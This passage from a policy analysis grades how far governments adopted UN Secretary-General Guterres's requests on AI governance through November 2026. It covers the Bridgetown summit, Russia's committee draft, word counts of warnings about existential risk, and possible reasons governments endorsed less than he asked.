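The two remedies deal with different dangers. A switch would help if Barbados had come to depend on a model, for instance in its hospitals or its port, and the model began to behave erratically. It would not stop an agent that attacks the bank from a data centre abroad, because that agent would not be running under the government's contract with the company. The threat of having to pay is more useful against such an attack, since it gives the developer a reason to prevent it. But Barbados would have to find out whose agent it was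 and collect the money from a company in another country, and neither would be easy without that country's cooperation.

Mottley said that the horse had already bolted, and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. A small state can pass such a law, but a large company may find it cheaper to leave than to comply.

At the press conference, a reporter asked whether small states also needed enforceable rules, given that the framework did not exist yet and would not be binding. Part of Guterres's answer was about the climate. The UN's annual climate conference had collapsed in Turkey the day before, and he blamed the fossil fuel industry for pressing governments not to meet their responsibilities, according to *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a set of timed extracts published by the automated fact-checking site Verum Signal. The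 comparison was candid but does not help his case. Governments have had a binding climate treaty for decades, with a scientific panel and a yearly conference, and if industry pressure can defeat all that, it could certainly defeat a voluntary framework for AI.

### One year, and a call without signatories

Reports of what Guterres asked for differ. According to the UN, he called on member states to "begin discussions on" a framework. According to the French agency AFP, as relayed by Mediafax, he asked them to coordinate their efforts and develop a framework within the next year, open to all countries and backed by independent and credible oversight. Xinhua also reports the one-year limit. Both accounts could be accurate, because he spoke several times that day. A government could satisfy the first request with a single meeting, but the second would require a finished document by November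 2027.

The organisers issued a closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. They had announced that the summit would produce only calls and pledges, with no negotiated outcome. The text is a political appeal by the two hosts, as Berliner Zeitung points out, and contains no firm promises of money. Delegations did not negotiate or vote on it, and attending did not commit them to it. Radio Generation, a Kenyan broadcaster, reported that Guterres wanted a global system for regulating AI, but Gill had rejected a nearly identical description of the framework.

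Mottley reported that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This was very probably the Norwegian and Finnish call, since the UN expected ministers from both countries to attend. Participants also proposed that governments, companies and charities give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI. The hosts' text urges more investment in AI capacity in developing countries.

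The largest sum mentioned was a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges for the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. That is thirty times the amount that governments deleted from the first draft of the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The hosts named no donors. Guterres told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, but as Verum Signal noted, he had proposed it to the Assembly. This small error made the fund sound closer to existing than it was.

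Without a negotiated text, Guterres could describe what he wanted in full, but nobody else is responsible for producing it. Had the hosts asked everyone present to agree on the wording, they might have spent the day on edits and lost the words "independent oversight".

It is unclear who will join the appeal. The UN expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts in Bridgetown, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either government. It also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan say that neither country had backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Gill helped organise the summit, so he had no reason to understate its prospects.

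Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also sent a mixed message. He said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and then that it needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries. These statements are compatible if he meant that existing, tested systems should reach more people while new ones arrive more slowly, but they are hard to reconcile if the systems that spread are the newest ones.

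### Russia's resolution in the Second Committee

The day after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a separate Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-authored it.

The draft has thirteen points. According to CNews, it calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. Under the draft, everyone must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It excludes military uses. Accounts of the draft mention neither the loss of control over AI nor the framework Guterres had asked for the day before.

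Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said the supporters were countries that wanted to build their digital future without taking orders from "a handful of states and corporations". He told Sputnik (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026) that Western governments had used various pretexts to delay decisions on important issues, above all technology sharing and development assistance. This is an opponent's account of their motives and may be incomplete, but it is plausible because the same governments had insisted in 2024 that technology be transferred only on terms the owner accepts. They may also have been unwilling to support any text by Russia, which was at war with Ukraine.

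The West was probably not Russia's only problem. China's resolution of July 2024, also about access for developing countries, had more than 140 sponsors and passed without a vote. Russia won just over half as many supporters on a similar theme. The Group of 77 alone has more than 130 members, so at least fifty developing countries abstained, voted against the draft or stayed away. Some may have disliked the attack on monopolies. Others perhaps saw no benefit in a second text on a subject the Assembly had already covered, and did not want to annoy the countries they hoped would help pay for access.

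The draft still passed, but the 57 votes against it were the largest opposition yet to a UN resolution on civilian AI. The Assembly had adopted the earlier ones without a vote.

The plenary was due to consider the draft in December, and a reversal there would require many governments to change their minds.

Within a day of each other, Guterres and Russia both complained that too few companies and countries control AI. Both wanted to address this by spreading the technology, but Guterres also wanted independent people to check the most advanced models. Russia had told the Security Council in 2023 that it opposed supranational oversight.

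### The Council debate of 24 November

While the Second Committee was dealing with the Russian draft, Guterres addressed the Security Council in a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Yeni Şafak reports that he named three main risks to international peace.

The first was the use of AI in war, from intelligence to the choice of targets, at a time when armed groups as well as states can obtain increasingly autonomous weapons. He renewed his demand for a binding treaty on such weapons, days after the talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate one. He said commanders must not escape blame for civilian deaths with the excuse that "the algorithm did it". He also told technology companies that they might be legally responsible when their products contribute to violations of humanitarian law or human rights.

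The second risk was disinformation. He warned that a faked voice or video could wreck a peace process or incite violence, and that such attacks are often meant to silence women in politics.

The third was an "uncontrolled race" for AI, driven by profit and rivalry between powers. The harms he described were rising demand for energy, water and minerals, and the exclusion of developing countries from decisions about technologies that will shape their economies. This sounds closest to his September warning, but he did not explain how a race might end with people losing control, even though this was one of his last chances to put that danger to the Council in plain terms.

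His proposals overlapped with the framework. He asked for common standards for advanced systems, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and credible independent oversight. He also asked for direct lines of communication between countries, so that they would not mistake an accident for an attack. He said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had won public trust through oversight and accountability, and that "the same standard must apply to artificial intelligence". As in September 2025, he drew a principle from the comparison but did not ask for a new agency.

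Guterres said in Bridgetown that he would advise his successor, who takes office in January 2027, to pay particular attention to the control of AI, Mediafax reported. More than ten months of the year he gave governments will fall in his successor's term, and the General Assembly has not instructed the next Secretary-General to hold them to that deadline.

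## How much of what Guterres said and asked for was adopted

By the end of November 2026, governments at the UN had adopted three of Guterres's eight main requests on AI, all in non-binding form. They had sent two others for study or discussion, mentioned two in general terms and left one out.

These results come from a scale with five steps:

- **Absent:** no adopted text contains the request.
- **Mentioned in general terms:** governments name the aim, but nobody has to do anything about it.
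- **Sent for study or discussion:** governments give someone the task of examining or negotiating it.
- **Adopted without binding force:** governments accept the substance in a text that creates no legal duty for states.
- **Binding:** states have a legal duty to comply.

Only texts that governments agreed or voted on at the UN count as adopted, which excludes the Advisory Body's reports, the Paris Call and the hosts' appeal from Bridgetown. Each grade also depends on what governments did with the substance of the request, so even an overwhelming vote to begin talks on a ban counts only as adopting talks.

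### Eight requests and their results

| Request | When Guterres asked | Nearest adopted text | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with monitoring powers | June and July 2023 | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Absent |
| Scientific panel | September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Adopted without binding force |
| Global dialogue | September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Adopted without binding force |
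| Fund for AI capacity | September 2024, again in 2026 | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Sent for study or discussion |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | July 2023 | Decision of the Geneva conference, November 2026 | Sent for study or discussion |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | July 2023 | Assembly resolution on nuclear command systems, 2025 | Adopted without binding force |
| Red lines | June 2023, again in July 2026 | US-led resolution 78/265, 2024 | Mentioned in general terms |
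| Risk management framework | September 2026 | Resolution 78/265 and the Compact, 2024 | Mentioned in general terms |

A generous reader could move the agency up one step, because the principles of the Compact, printed in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), include cooperation capable of "identifying, anticipating, assessing, monitoring and adapting to emerging technologies". But "monitoring" here describes how governments hope to work together, and the Compact doesn't assign it to any institution. The Advisory Body did study an agency, but it was Guterres who gave it that task.

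No government or company has to give the panel anything. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly uses the verb "requires" only for people who want to join the panel. One could argue that the panel deserves the top grade because it exists and the Secretariat has to support it, but these are duties within the UN.

Guterres's request for the fund has not been granted, but governments did ask him for financing options, which he had delivered by September 2025. He described a mix of philanthropic money, loans on easy terms, donated computing time, shared regional centres and fellowships. More than a year later, he was still looking for donors.

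Of the three successes, the one on nuclear weapons is the weakest. Guterres had urged "agreement on the general principle" that humans must keep control. More than a hundred governments accepted that principle, but the United States and Russia, whose weapons matter most, voted no. The Pact's action on nuclear disarmament also does not mention AI. The grade reflects the broad support, and it would be lower on a scale that gave extra weight to nuclear powers.

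The grade for red lines depends on what the phrase means. According to the UN transcript of his June 2023 briefing, Guterres wanted "intergovernmental processes defining some red lines", and his example was autonomous weapons. In 2026 he meant limits that protect human rights. Resolution 78/265 comes close to the second meaning, because governments called on one another not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law. But developers should be able to tell from a red line where to stop, and the resolution doesn't prohibit any specific system or use. If red lines mean abilities that nobody should build, the grade would be "absent".

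The framework's grade is provisional because Guterres gave governments until November 2027. In 2024 they accepted weaker versions of its elements, but in separate sentences with no shared framework connecting them.

### How far the result depends on the list

Governments created the panel and the dialogue in a single resolution, and counting them as one request would change the result from three out of eight to two out of seven. The count also gives every row equal weight, although governments give up far more by accepting a ban on a type of weapon than by agreeing to an annual two-day meeting.

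Counting Guterres's other requests would add little to what was adopted. In July 2023 he also previewed a recommendation for a global framework to strengthen oversight of AI in counter-terrorism. In the Pact, governments promise to address the misuse of new technologies "for terrorist purposes". That promise covers what terrorists do, whereas Guterres wanted checks on what governments do against them. He also wanted a multilateral process to write norms for military AI, but the Pact commits governments only to keep assessing its risks.

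The scale does not count results achieved outside negotiated texts. For example, the capacity-building network began with an invitation from Guterres. The child safety pledge he proposed in Geneva is addressed to companies, so little can be concluded from the Assembly's silence on it.

Guterres judged the results more favourably. When he launched the dialogue in September 2025, he said the UN had "moved from principles to practice" in twelve months. This is fair if the comparison starts in September 2024, when he backed a package that included the panel and the dialogue. The record is much poorer when compared with his July 2023 speech, in which he asked for a weapons treaty, a rule on nuclear weapons and an entity to administer monitoring. Governments have adopted only the rule on nuclear weapons, over the objections of two nuclear powers.

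None of the grades shows that his request caused the result. The panel and the dialogue were already in the Compact's first draft in April 2024, five months before he endorsed the Advisory Body's final recommendations. He may have helped to put them there, since he had named the UN's climate panel as a model in 2023 and the Advisory Body had published its first report that December. But governments may also have wanted both for their own reasons. Their positions can also shape what a Secretary-General requests, and one who asks for what they are already prepared to give will look successful on any scale of this kind. Showing that he made the difference would require evidence of which delegations proposed a provision and whether they were acting on his advice, which the published drafts of the Compact do not contain.

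### Counting the words

Guterres's words on ten occasions can be compared with governments' words: his press briefing and Security Council speech in the summer of 2023, his address to the General Assembly that September, Bletchley Park, Davos, the Paris summit, the launch of the dialogue, Geneva, the press remarks of 16 September 2026, and Bridgetown. The table gives counts for five of these and for three adopted texts. Lengths in words are rounded. The "control" column excludes control of weapons.

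| Text | Length | "Existential" | "Extinction" | "Catastrophic" | "Control" of AI | Whose warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press briefing, June 2023 (opening statement) | 800 words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Scientists and experts |
| Security Council, July 2023 | 1,500 words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | AI's creators |
| Paris, February 2025 | 750 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No such warning |
| Launch of the dialogue, September 2025 | 600 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No such warning |
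| Geneva, July 2026 | 1,800 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | His own, in other terms |
| Pact for the Future, without annexes | 36 pages | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Governments, not about AI by name |
| Compact, introduction and principles | Under 3 pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Governments, about unknown risks |
| Resolution 79/325 | 1,100 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No such warning |

Guterres gave two of the speeches, to the Security Council and in Paris, partly in French. The UN's web pages print each one more than once, as delivered and entirely in English, so a search of the whole page would inflate the totals. The figures are for one English version of each.

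Guterres and the governments both rarely used words for existential or catastrophic risk. In about 5,450 words of prepared remarks across five speeches, Guterres used "existential" twice, "catastrophic" once and "extinction" never. The Geneva speech, the longest of the five, contains none of these words in the relevant sense, but it contains "child" or "children" sixteen times. Someone who knew only these speeches would not think that his position differed much from the governments'.

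Guterres used more alarming language when he spoke without a script. Answering questions in June 2023, he said AI might have "catastrophic consequences" and spoke of a monster that nobody could control. Including those answers would raise each of the last two counts for that day by one.

The counts also leave out five of the ten occasions: the 2023 Assembly address, Bletchley Park, Davos, the September 2026 press remarks and Bridgetown. Guterres used "existential" on all of these occasions except Bletchley Park, so the two uses in the table are not his total and make him look more cautious than he was.

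The four words were also not counted in several adopted texts: the Chinese-led resolution of July 2024, the Compact's five objectives (including the one on AI), and the resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The US-led resolution does not contain "existential", but the other three words were not counted there either.

### Reported and asserted warnings

In June 2023 Guterres said that experts had declared AI an existential threat, and in September 2026 he named runaway AI as one himself. These two examples suggest that he moved from reporting the scientists' warning to making it himself, but they may not be enough to establish that.

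The occasions in between do not fit the pattern. In September 2023 he was already speaking for himself, though about "disruptive technologies" in general. Four months later, at Davos, he spoke for himself about AI, with the hedge "serious, even existential". At Bletchley Park he listed loss of control among present threats without calling it existential. Neither of the two 2025 speeches counted here contains a warning about survival, his own or anyone else's. In Geneva, speaking for himself, he warned that people might soon lose the ability to set the terms of life with machines. Two months after his plainest statement, he told the Bridgetown summit what scientists and pioneers of the technology had said.

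Guterres became more willing to assert the danger himself and had begun doing so by early 2024, but he also continued to attribute the warning to others. The audience does not fully explain which approach he took. He attributed the warning to others when he wanted something from governments, in the Security Council and in Bridgetown, but he also did so before reporters in June 2023. Ten occasions are too few to establish the reason.

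The difference between reporting a claim and asserting it is not always clear, either. In July 2023 Guterres attributed the warning of existential risks to AI's creators, and moments later he said himself that AI posed a long-term global risk. A coder who marked the whole speech "reported" would miss that he made the second claim himself.

### What the same word can mean

The American ambassador's speech on resolution 78/265 shows how badly a count of the word "existential" can mislead. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes her as saying that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". She would score as highly on that count as Guterres did in July 2023, although her example was deepfakes in politics.

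Guterres also left the meaning of "runaway" open in September 2026. Ten weeks earlier, he had opened his Geneva speech by saying that AI was "advancing at runaway speed", meaning that companies were deploying it faster than anyone could keep up. That makes the milder reading of the September remark easier to believe.

Counting mentions of "risk" would not be a better test. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) examined agreed documents from the UN, the OECD, the Group of Seven, NATO and other forums. He found that governments habitually balance the risks of AI against its opportunities and treat its spread as inevitable. A government that agrees to a sentence about "risks and opportunities" is following a convention and may not be alarmed about the risks.

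Governments did not use the word "catastrophic" about AI in any of the three UN texts in the table, but they have used it elsewhere. Natorski also cites the Bletchley Park declaration, in which governments accepted that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation among the areas of concern.

### One sentence and its nearest equivalents

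The sentence Guterres read to the Security Council in July 2023 can be compared with the closest wording in each of the three main texts.

| Text | Wording | Is it about AI? | Does it say how grave the risk is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres, July 2023 | "much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead" | Yes | Yes |
| Pact for the Future | "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make" | Not by name | Yes |
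| Global Digital Compact | "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" | Yes, among emerging technologies | No |
| Resolution 79/325 | "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence" | Yes | No |

Guterres named the technology and the gravity of the danger in one sentence. In the texts they adopted, governments used the word "existential" without tying it to any technology, and wrote about the risks of AI without saying how severe these might be.

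The Pact, adopted fourteen months after the speech, uses the same two adjectives in the same order. This is weak evidence of Guterres's influence, because people who write about global risks often use the two words together.

Nuclear war is the one existential danger that governments name in the Pact. In the text's second use of the word "existential", they say that nuclear war "could pose an existential threat to humanity". That sentence gives a specific cause, a degree of harm and a victim, all of which the AI passages lack. The main text of the Pact mentions AI only twice, once as an aid to development and once in connection with armies.

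Resolution 79/325 is the furthest from the speech, although it is the only one of the three devoted entirely to AI. The word "risks" appears once and "capacity-building" three times. The resolution comes closest to addressing the problem of control when it lists "robust human oversight" among the topics for the dialogue. Oversight and control overlap, but a person can oversee a system by reading its reports without being able to stop it.

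Two other passages of the Pact could cover an AI catastrophe, though neither mentions one. Governments acknowledge global challenges that "could overwhelm and threaten all of humanity". They also define "complex global shocks" as events that severely harm a large share of the world's countries and people, across several sectors at once. A failure of widely used AI systems could easily fit that definition. But the action on shocks concerns the response after harm has begun, and in it governments ask the Secretary-General only to consider ways of improving the UN's response within his existing authority.

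## Why governments endorsed less than Guterres asked for

Five explanations for the gap are plausible, and more than one can be true. Governments may doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may accept the danger but not want the UN to govern AI. Most may be willing to accept stronger wording, which a few states then get removed. Most may care more about access to the technology. Or Guterres may use stronger language than governments do because he can give a speech without anyone's agreement and because alarm supports a larger role for the UN.

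Each explanation predicts something that the record can support or contradict.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Governments doubt the danger | Leaders rarely raise it, and governments do little about it at home |
| They do not want the UN in charge | They resist new UN bodies whatever they think of the risk, and act at home or in groups they choose |
| Consensus lets a few states weaken the wording | Texts that pass by vote are stronger than consensus texts, and early drafts are stronger than final ones |
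| Access matters more to most of them | Developing countries use their bargaining power to get skills, data and computing |
| The Secretariat gains from alarm | Guterres sounds most alarmed when a new UN role is at stake |

### What leaders said in New York and did at home

The speeches leaders give to the General Assembly each September are a good place to look for doubt, because no other government has to approve them. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a database of these speeches, reports that ambassadors to the UN gave only 7 per cent of them. It also quotes a spokesperson for Germany's UN mission, who called the speeches "the most sovereign thing that a country does as a member of the UN". Governments use the speeches to improve their image, so they are not a direct record of what leaders believe, but they are closer to one than resolutions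 are.

AI was a common subject in 2026, although the counts differ.

| Who counted | Speakers in 2026 | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Gill, the UN's technology envoy | 135 | Close to 50 in 2025, three in 2017 |
| Khalilur Rahman, president of the Assembly | 128 of 194 | Five in 2022 |
| An analysis reported by Anews | 122 | None given |

Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill said on a podcast that 135 countries "mentioned AI, including its risks", according to the transcript Goldberg published in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. The UN's own news story, carried later by Global Issues, reported that 135 leaders had "brought up concerns". That is a stronger claim, because a leader can mention AI without expressing concern about it, for example by promising to build a data centre.

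Rahman's figure comes from his closing speech, which allAfrica's *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) summarises. He said more delegations had discussed AI than climate change. The next day, his own spokesperson told reporters that nearly three-quarters of participants had raised climate and just over 60 per cent had raised AI, according to Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). Her numbers were preliminary, and Rahman may have meant longer discussions, not brief mentions. His ranking is therefore doubtful, but well over half of the speakers raised AI in every count.

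Rahman heard questions of "control, accountability and equitable access", so the counts combine very different worries. They are evidence that governments are not indifferent, but they don't show how many believe that AI could kill very large numbers of people.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' legal duties, records that Oliver Dowden, then British deputy prime minister, repeated the extinction statement word for word in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2023. The United Kingdom has since joined the consensus on several UN texts that contain no such warning, and doubt about the danger is a poor explanation for that.

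Governments' domestic policies are also evidence that they did not simply disbelieve the warnings. By September 2024, Belfield wrote, the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all had some form of policy on the most advanced AI, driven by "profound national security concerns". The main fear was that AI would help people make cyberweapons and biological weapons, but governments also planned to test for loss of control. Ten countries and the EU's AI Office belonged to a network of institutes that would carry out the tests.

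Still, a government can worry about terrorists using chatbots and also think that human extinction from AI is science fiction. Most official action has addressed misuse, which fits easily into the work of existing security agencies. So where governments have doubts, they are probably about the worst outcome and about AI acting on its own. A leader with those doubts would willingly sign a text about "risks" but see no need for the word "existential".

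### The United States under two presidents

The United States is the best test of whether governments resist a UN role for reasons other than how dangerous they think AI is, because its view of the danger changed between administrations.

The Biden administration used the UN willingly when the aim was to agree on principles. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2024), the White House said it had gone to the General Assembly to have "a truly global conversation" about AI. Negotiating the American resolution took nearly four months, and Sullivan called the result a baseline for next steps.

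In April 2024, as negotiations on the Global Digital Compact began, American diplomats gave other governments a confidential paper saying that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature" because nobody had yet established what existing UN agencies were unable to do. Devex obtained the paper and reported on it in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. In *GDC submission United States*, the US government had also asked participants to be practical about the Compact's scope, since expert forums elsewhere could deal with some topics better.

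The question was reasonable, because the Advisory Body did not publish its analysis of the gaps until that September. In April, governments were considering a panel, a dialogue and a fund before they had read the case for them. But a government can also call a proposal "premature" to avoid rejecting it openly. That motive would fit the weakening of the fund in later drafts, though other governments shared Washington's doubts. The United States accepted the panel and the dialogue when the Assembly adopted the Compact.

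Donald Trump's administration gives different reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's alternative, in which American standards spread as other countries build on American chips, models and software, and no treaty is necessary.

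Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has rejected global governance of AI in similar words at least three times. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point in Delhi in February 2026 and at the Council that September, where he said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes the September 2026 speech and reports that a day earlier Trump had criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all".

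Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". His worry had a basis, since supporters of an international agency do hope that talks will lead there.

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about the danger of AI. Biden's wrote rules for large training runs, while Trump has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Yet both resisted giving the UN new institutions, which suggests that American opposition depends less on beliefs about AI than on a preference for arrangements the United States can shape. The preference is stronger under Trump, whose diplomats voted against the panel's members, whereas Biden's objected in private and then joined the consensus. Some of the hostility has nothing to do with AI, since Trump's administration has also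 withdrawn from several UN agencies and cut the organisation's funding, as Slodkowski (2026) points out in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*.

The Trump administration also acts as if some of the danger is real. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release. The order explicitly avoids licensing, but the government presumably wants early access because it thinks the models might be dangerous.

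Other governments had doubts about UN institutions too. The UK government's *GDC submission United Kingdom* asked that the Compact not "duplicate or establish new structures" that would distract from implementing it. *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes how Russia, China and several Arab governments tried about a decade earlier to bring the internet under the UN's telecommunications agency. CEPA fears that they will use AI in the same way. A democracy that shares the scientists' fears could therefore still hesitate to strengthen an organisation in which those governments vote.

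China says it is more open, and the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. That stops short of asking for inspectors, which China has never proposed. But it made the United States look isolated by September 2026, when Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted Trump even with Xi Jinping. Gill had been more diplomatic a year earlier. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports his view that people had misread Washington's scepticism and that there was room for American leadership.

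Resistance to the UN therefore explains much of the United States' position and some of its allies', but not why most governments endorsed less than Guterres asked for. In February 2026, 117 governments voted for the panel's members over American objections, and that majority could have asked for more.

### What developing countries asked for

Most of that potential majority belongs to the Group of 77 and China, whose public statements are consistent. In August 2025 its speaker wanted governance to take account of AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical implications", according to the United Nations summary, a list that does not include safety or security. In February 2026 the group named AI's benefits as better public services, education, health and progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, as the United Nations recorded.

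Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador, who helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, described them in much the same way at an event in New York three days before its adoption. The process had been inclusive and transparent "but it was difficult", he said, according to the transcript in Carnegie Council's *Unlocking Cooperation*. He compared the difficulties with those of "countries like mine that are lagging behind" and of the 2.6 billion people without an internet connection. He blamed much of the trouble in multilateral talks on an "empathy gap" between countries.

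His Swedish colleague, Anna Karin Eneström, recalled 18 months of work and consultations with as many as 700 participants. She said governments had to choose between a more equal world and a less equal one. Neither ambassador mentioned catastrophic risk in these opening answers, although Milambo agreed that safeguards were necessary. The event was called AI for All, which would have encouraged them to talk about inclusion. But if governments had seriously disputed extinction or loss of control in the negotiations, one might expect the ambassadors to mention it at least briefly.

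Access comes first because most countries have little computing power of their own. According to the Scientific Panel's report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth. Even close partners of the United States worry about being cut off. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many members of a US-led supply-chain group wanted assurances that they would keep their access to such systems, participants told the same researchers.

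However, the group's statements are imperfect evidence of its members' concerns. Its more than 130 countries have to agree on a position before they negotiate with anyone else, and concerns that only some of them share tend to drop out. Two members have shown concern about AI safety that the group's statements don't reflect. Mozambique told the Security Council in 2023 that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in 2026.

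Even with that allowance, the priority on access best explains the adopted texts. The promises about skills, data and computing stayed in every draft, and the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 both contain them. Developing countries did not use their numbers to insist on stronger warnings because they were bargaining for access, and they needed the cooperation of the countries that own the technology to get it.

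### Votes, consensus and smaller groups

The talks on autonomous weapons come close to a controlled comparison of voting with consensus. In October 2026, a large majority in New York voted for negotiations. Three weeks later in Geneva, many of the same governments failed to get them because decisions there required consensus, which let Russia and the United States block the text. Voting also allowed the General Assembly to adopt a 2025 resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems, although both countries voted against it.

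Governments have hardly ever voted on civilian AI, so no such comparison is possible there. The only contested resolution is the Russian draft that a committee approved in November 2026. A vote allows strong wording only if someone proposes it, and published accounts of the draft do not mention loss of control.

The Compact's drafting history suggests that the need for consensus is not a complete explanation. Guterres lost some proposed mechanisms in the negotiations, such as the panel's early warnings, but no language about human survival, because the first draft contained none. However, the drafters knew the text would need consensus, and they may have left out words they expected a large power to reject. The drafts would not show a concession of that kind.

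CEPA makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the silence procedure, which treats silence as agreement, pushes governments into accepting language they dislike. Both complaints can be right, because a state with strong objections will break the silence, as several did in July 2024, while one with mild objections will let the text through.

If a few holdouts were the main obstacle, governments would probably use much stronger language when they can choose which other governments to negotiate with. They have had several chances to do so.

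| Text agreed outside the UN | Who joined | What they said about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries | Understanding "potential security aspects" is important |
| Washington statement, June 2026 | 35 countries | Chiefly about a pro-growth approach |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | Frontier models need control |

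The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley wording. Eight months later they supported a UN resolution which, as Natorski quotes it, went no further than "potential risks and challenges". As far as anyone knows, neither had become less worried. The resolution was about capacity-building, and it needed the support of countries that the British had not invited. So the subject of a text and the size of the group agreeing to it both seem to affect its wording.

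Agreements made outside the UN are not necessarily stronger. The Delhi declaration has the most signatures and the mildest warning. Free Malaysia Today reports that India delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures. The United States signed it after refusing to sign the previous year's declaration in Paris. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the American signature showed how little companies were being asked to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical, saying the important thing was to have any commitments at all and then make them binding.

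The leaders of the Group of Seven did not need agreement from Russia, China or the Group of 77 when they met in Évian in June 2026. They adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other discussions of AI were mostly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues. The presence of the United States may account for some of this. But Évian gives little support to the view that only the UN's rules keep rich governments from warning of catastrophe.

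The Norwegian and Finnish call is the best evidence that some governments would go further. More may join, since the call was only two months old at the end of November. For now it has 32 states, which suggests that only a minority of governments would go further.

Any government could test support for a warning about loss of control by proposing a sentence on it in the General Assembly and asking for a recorded vote. None has done so, probably because losing would show that the warning was unpopular, and winning without the United States would produce a text that the country with the leading AI companies had rejected.

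### Guterres's interests and his influence

Guterres could warn of extinction without negotiating with anyone, so some gap between his words and the governments' was inevitable. He may also have had a motive to exaggerate, because a danger to all of humanity strengthens the case for giving the UN a central role and for the offices he had set up. Devex's *Who will control the internet?* says he created the post of technology envoy in 2021 and the Advisory Body in 2023. The body's members, including the envoy, hoped that governments would incorporate their report into the Compact.

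The timing only partly supports the theory that Guterres raised the alarm mainly to enlarge the UN. He did combine the extinction warning with the idea of an agency in June 2023. But his main AI speeches in 2025 contained no warning about human survival, even though governments were then deciding on the panel and the dialogue, and alarm might have helped most. In September 2026, when his language was strongest, the first step he wanted was for the leading AI powers to talk to each other directly, which is an unlikely starting point for an official mainly trying to enlarge the UN.

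His staff also had a good reason to talk about inequality. EdexLive's *AI governance needs global guardrails* reports that in February 2026 Gill promoted a fund of up to three billion dollars for the 80 or 90 countries most at risk of falling behind. A fund of that size would considerably enlarge the UN's role, and developing countries would welcome it. Self-interest therefore gave them at least as much reason to talk about access as about extinction. A motive to exaggerate also does not make a warning false, particularly one that came from scientists and company heads outside the UN.

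The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that a campaign for a new norm, or standard of behaviour, reaches a tipping point once enough states have accepted it, which rarely happens before a third of them have. They added that some states matter more than others because the norm means little without them. A third of the UN's members is about 64, twice the number that backed the Norwegian and Finnish call. A norm about advanced AI would mean little without the United States.

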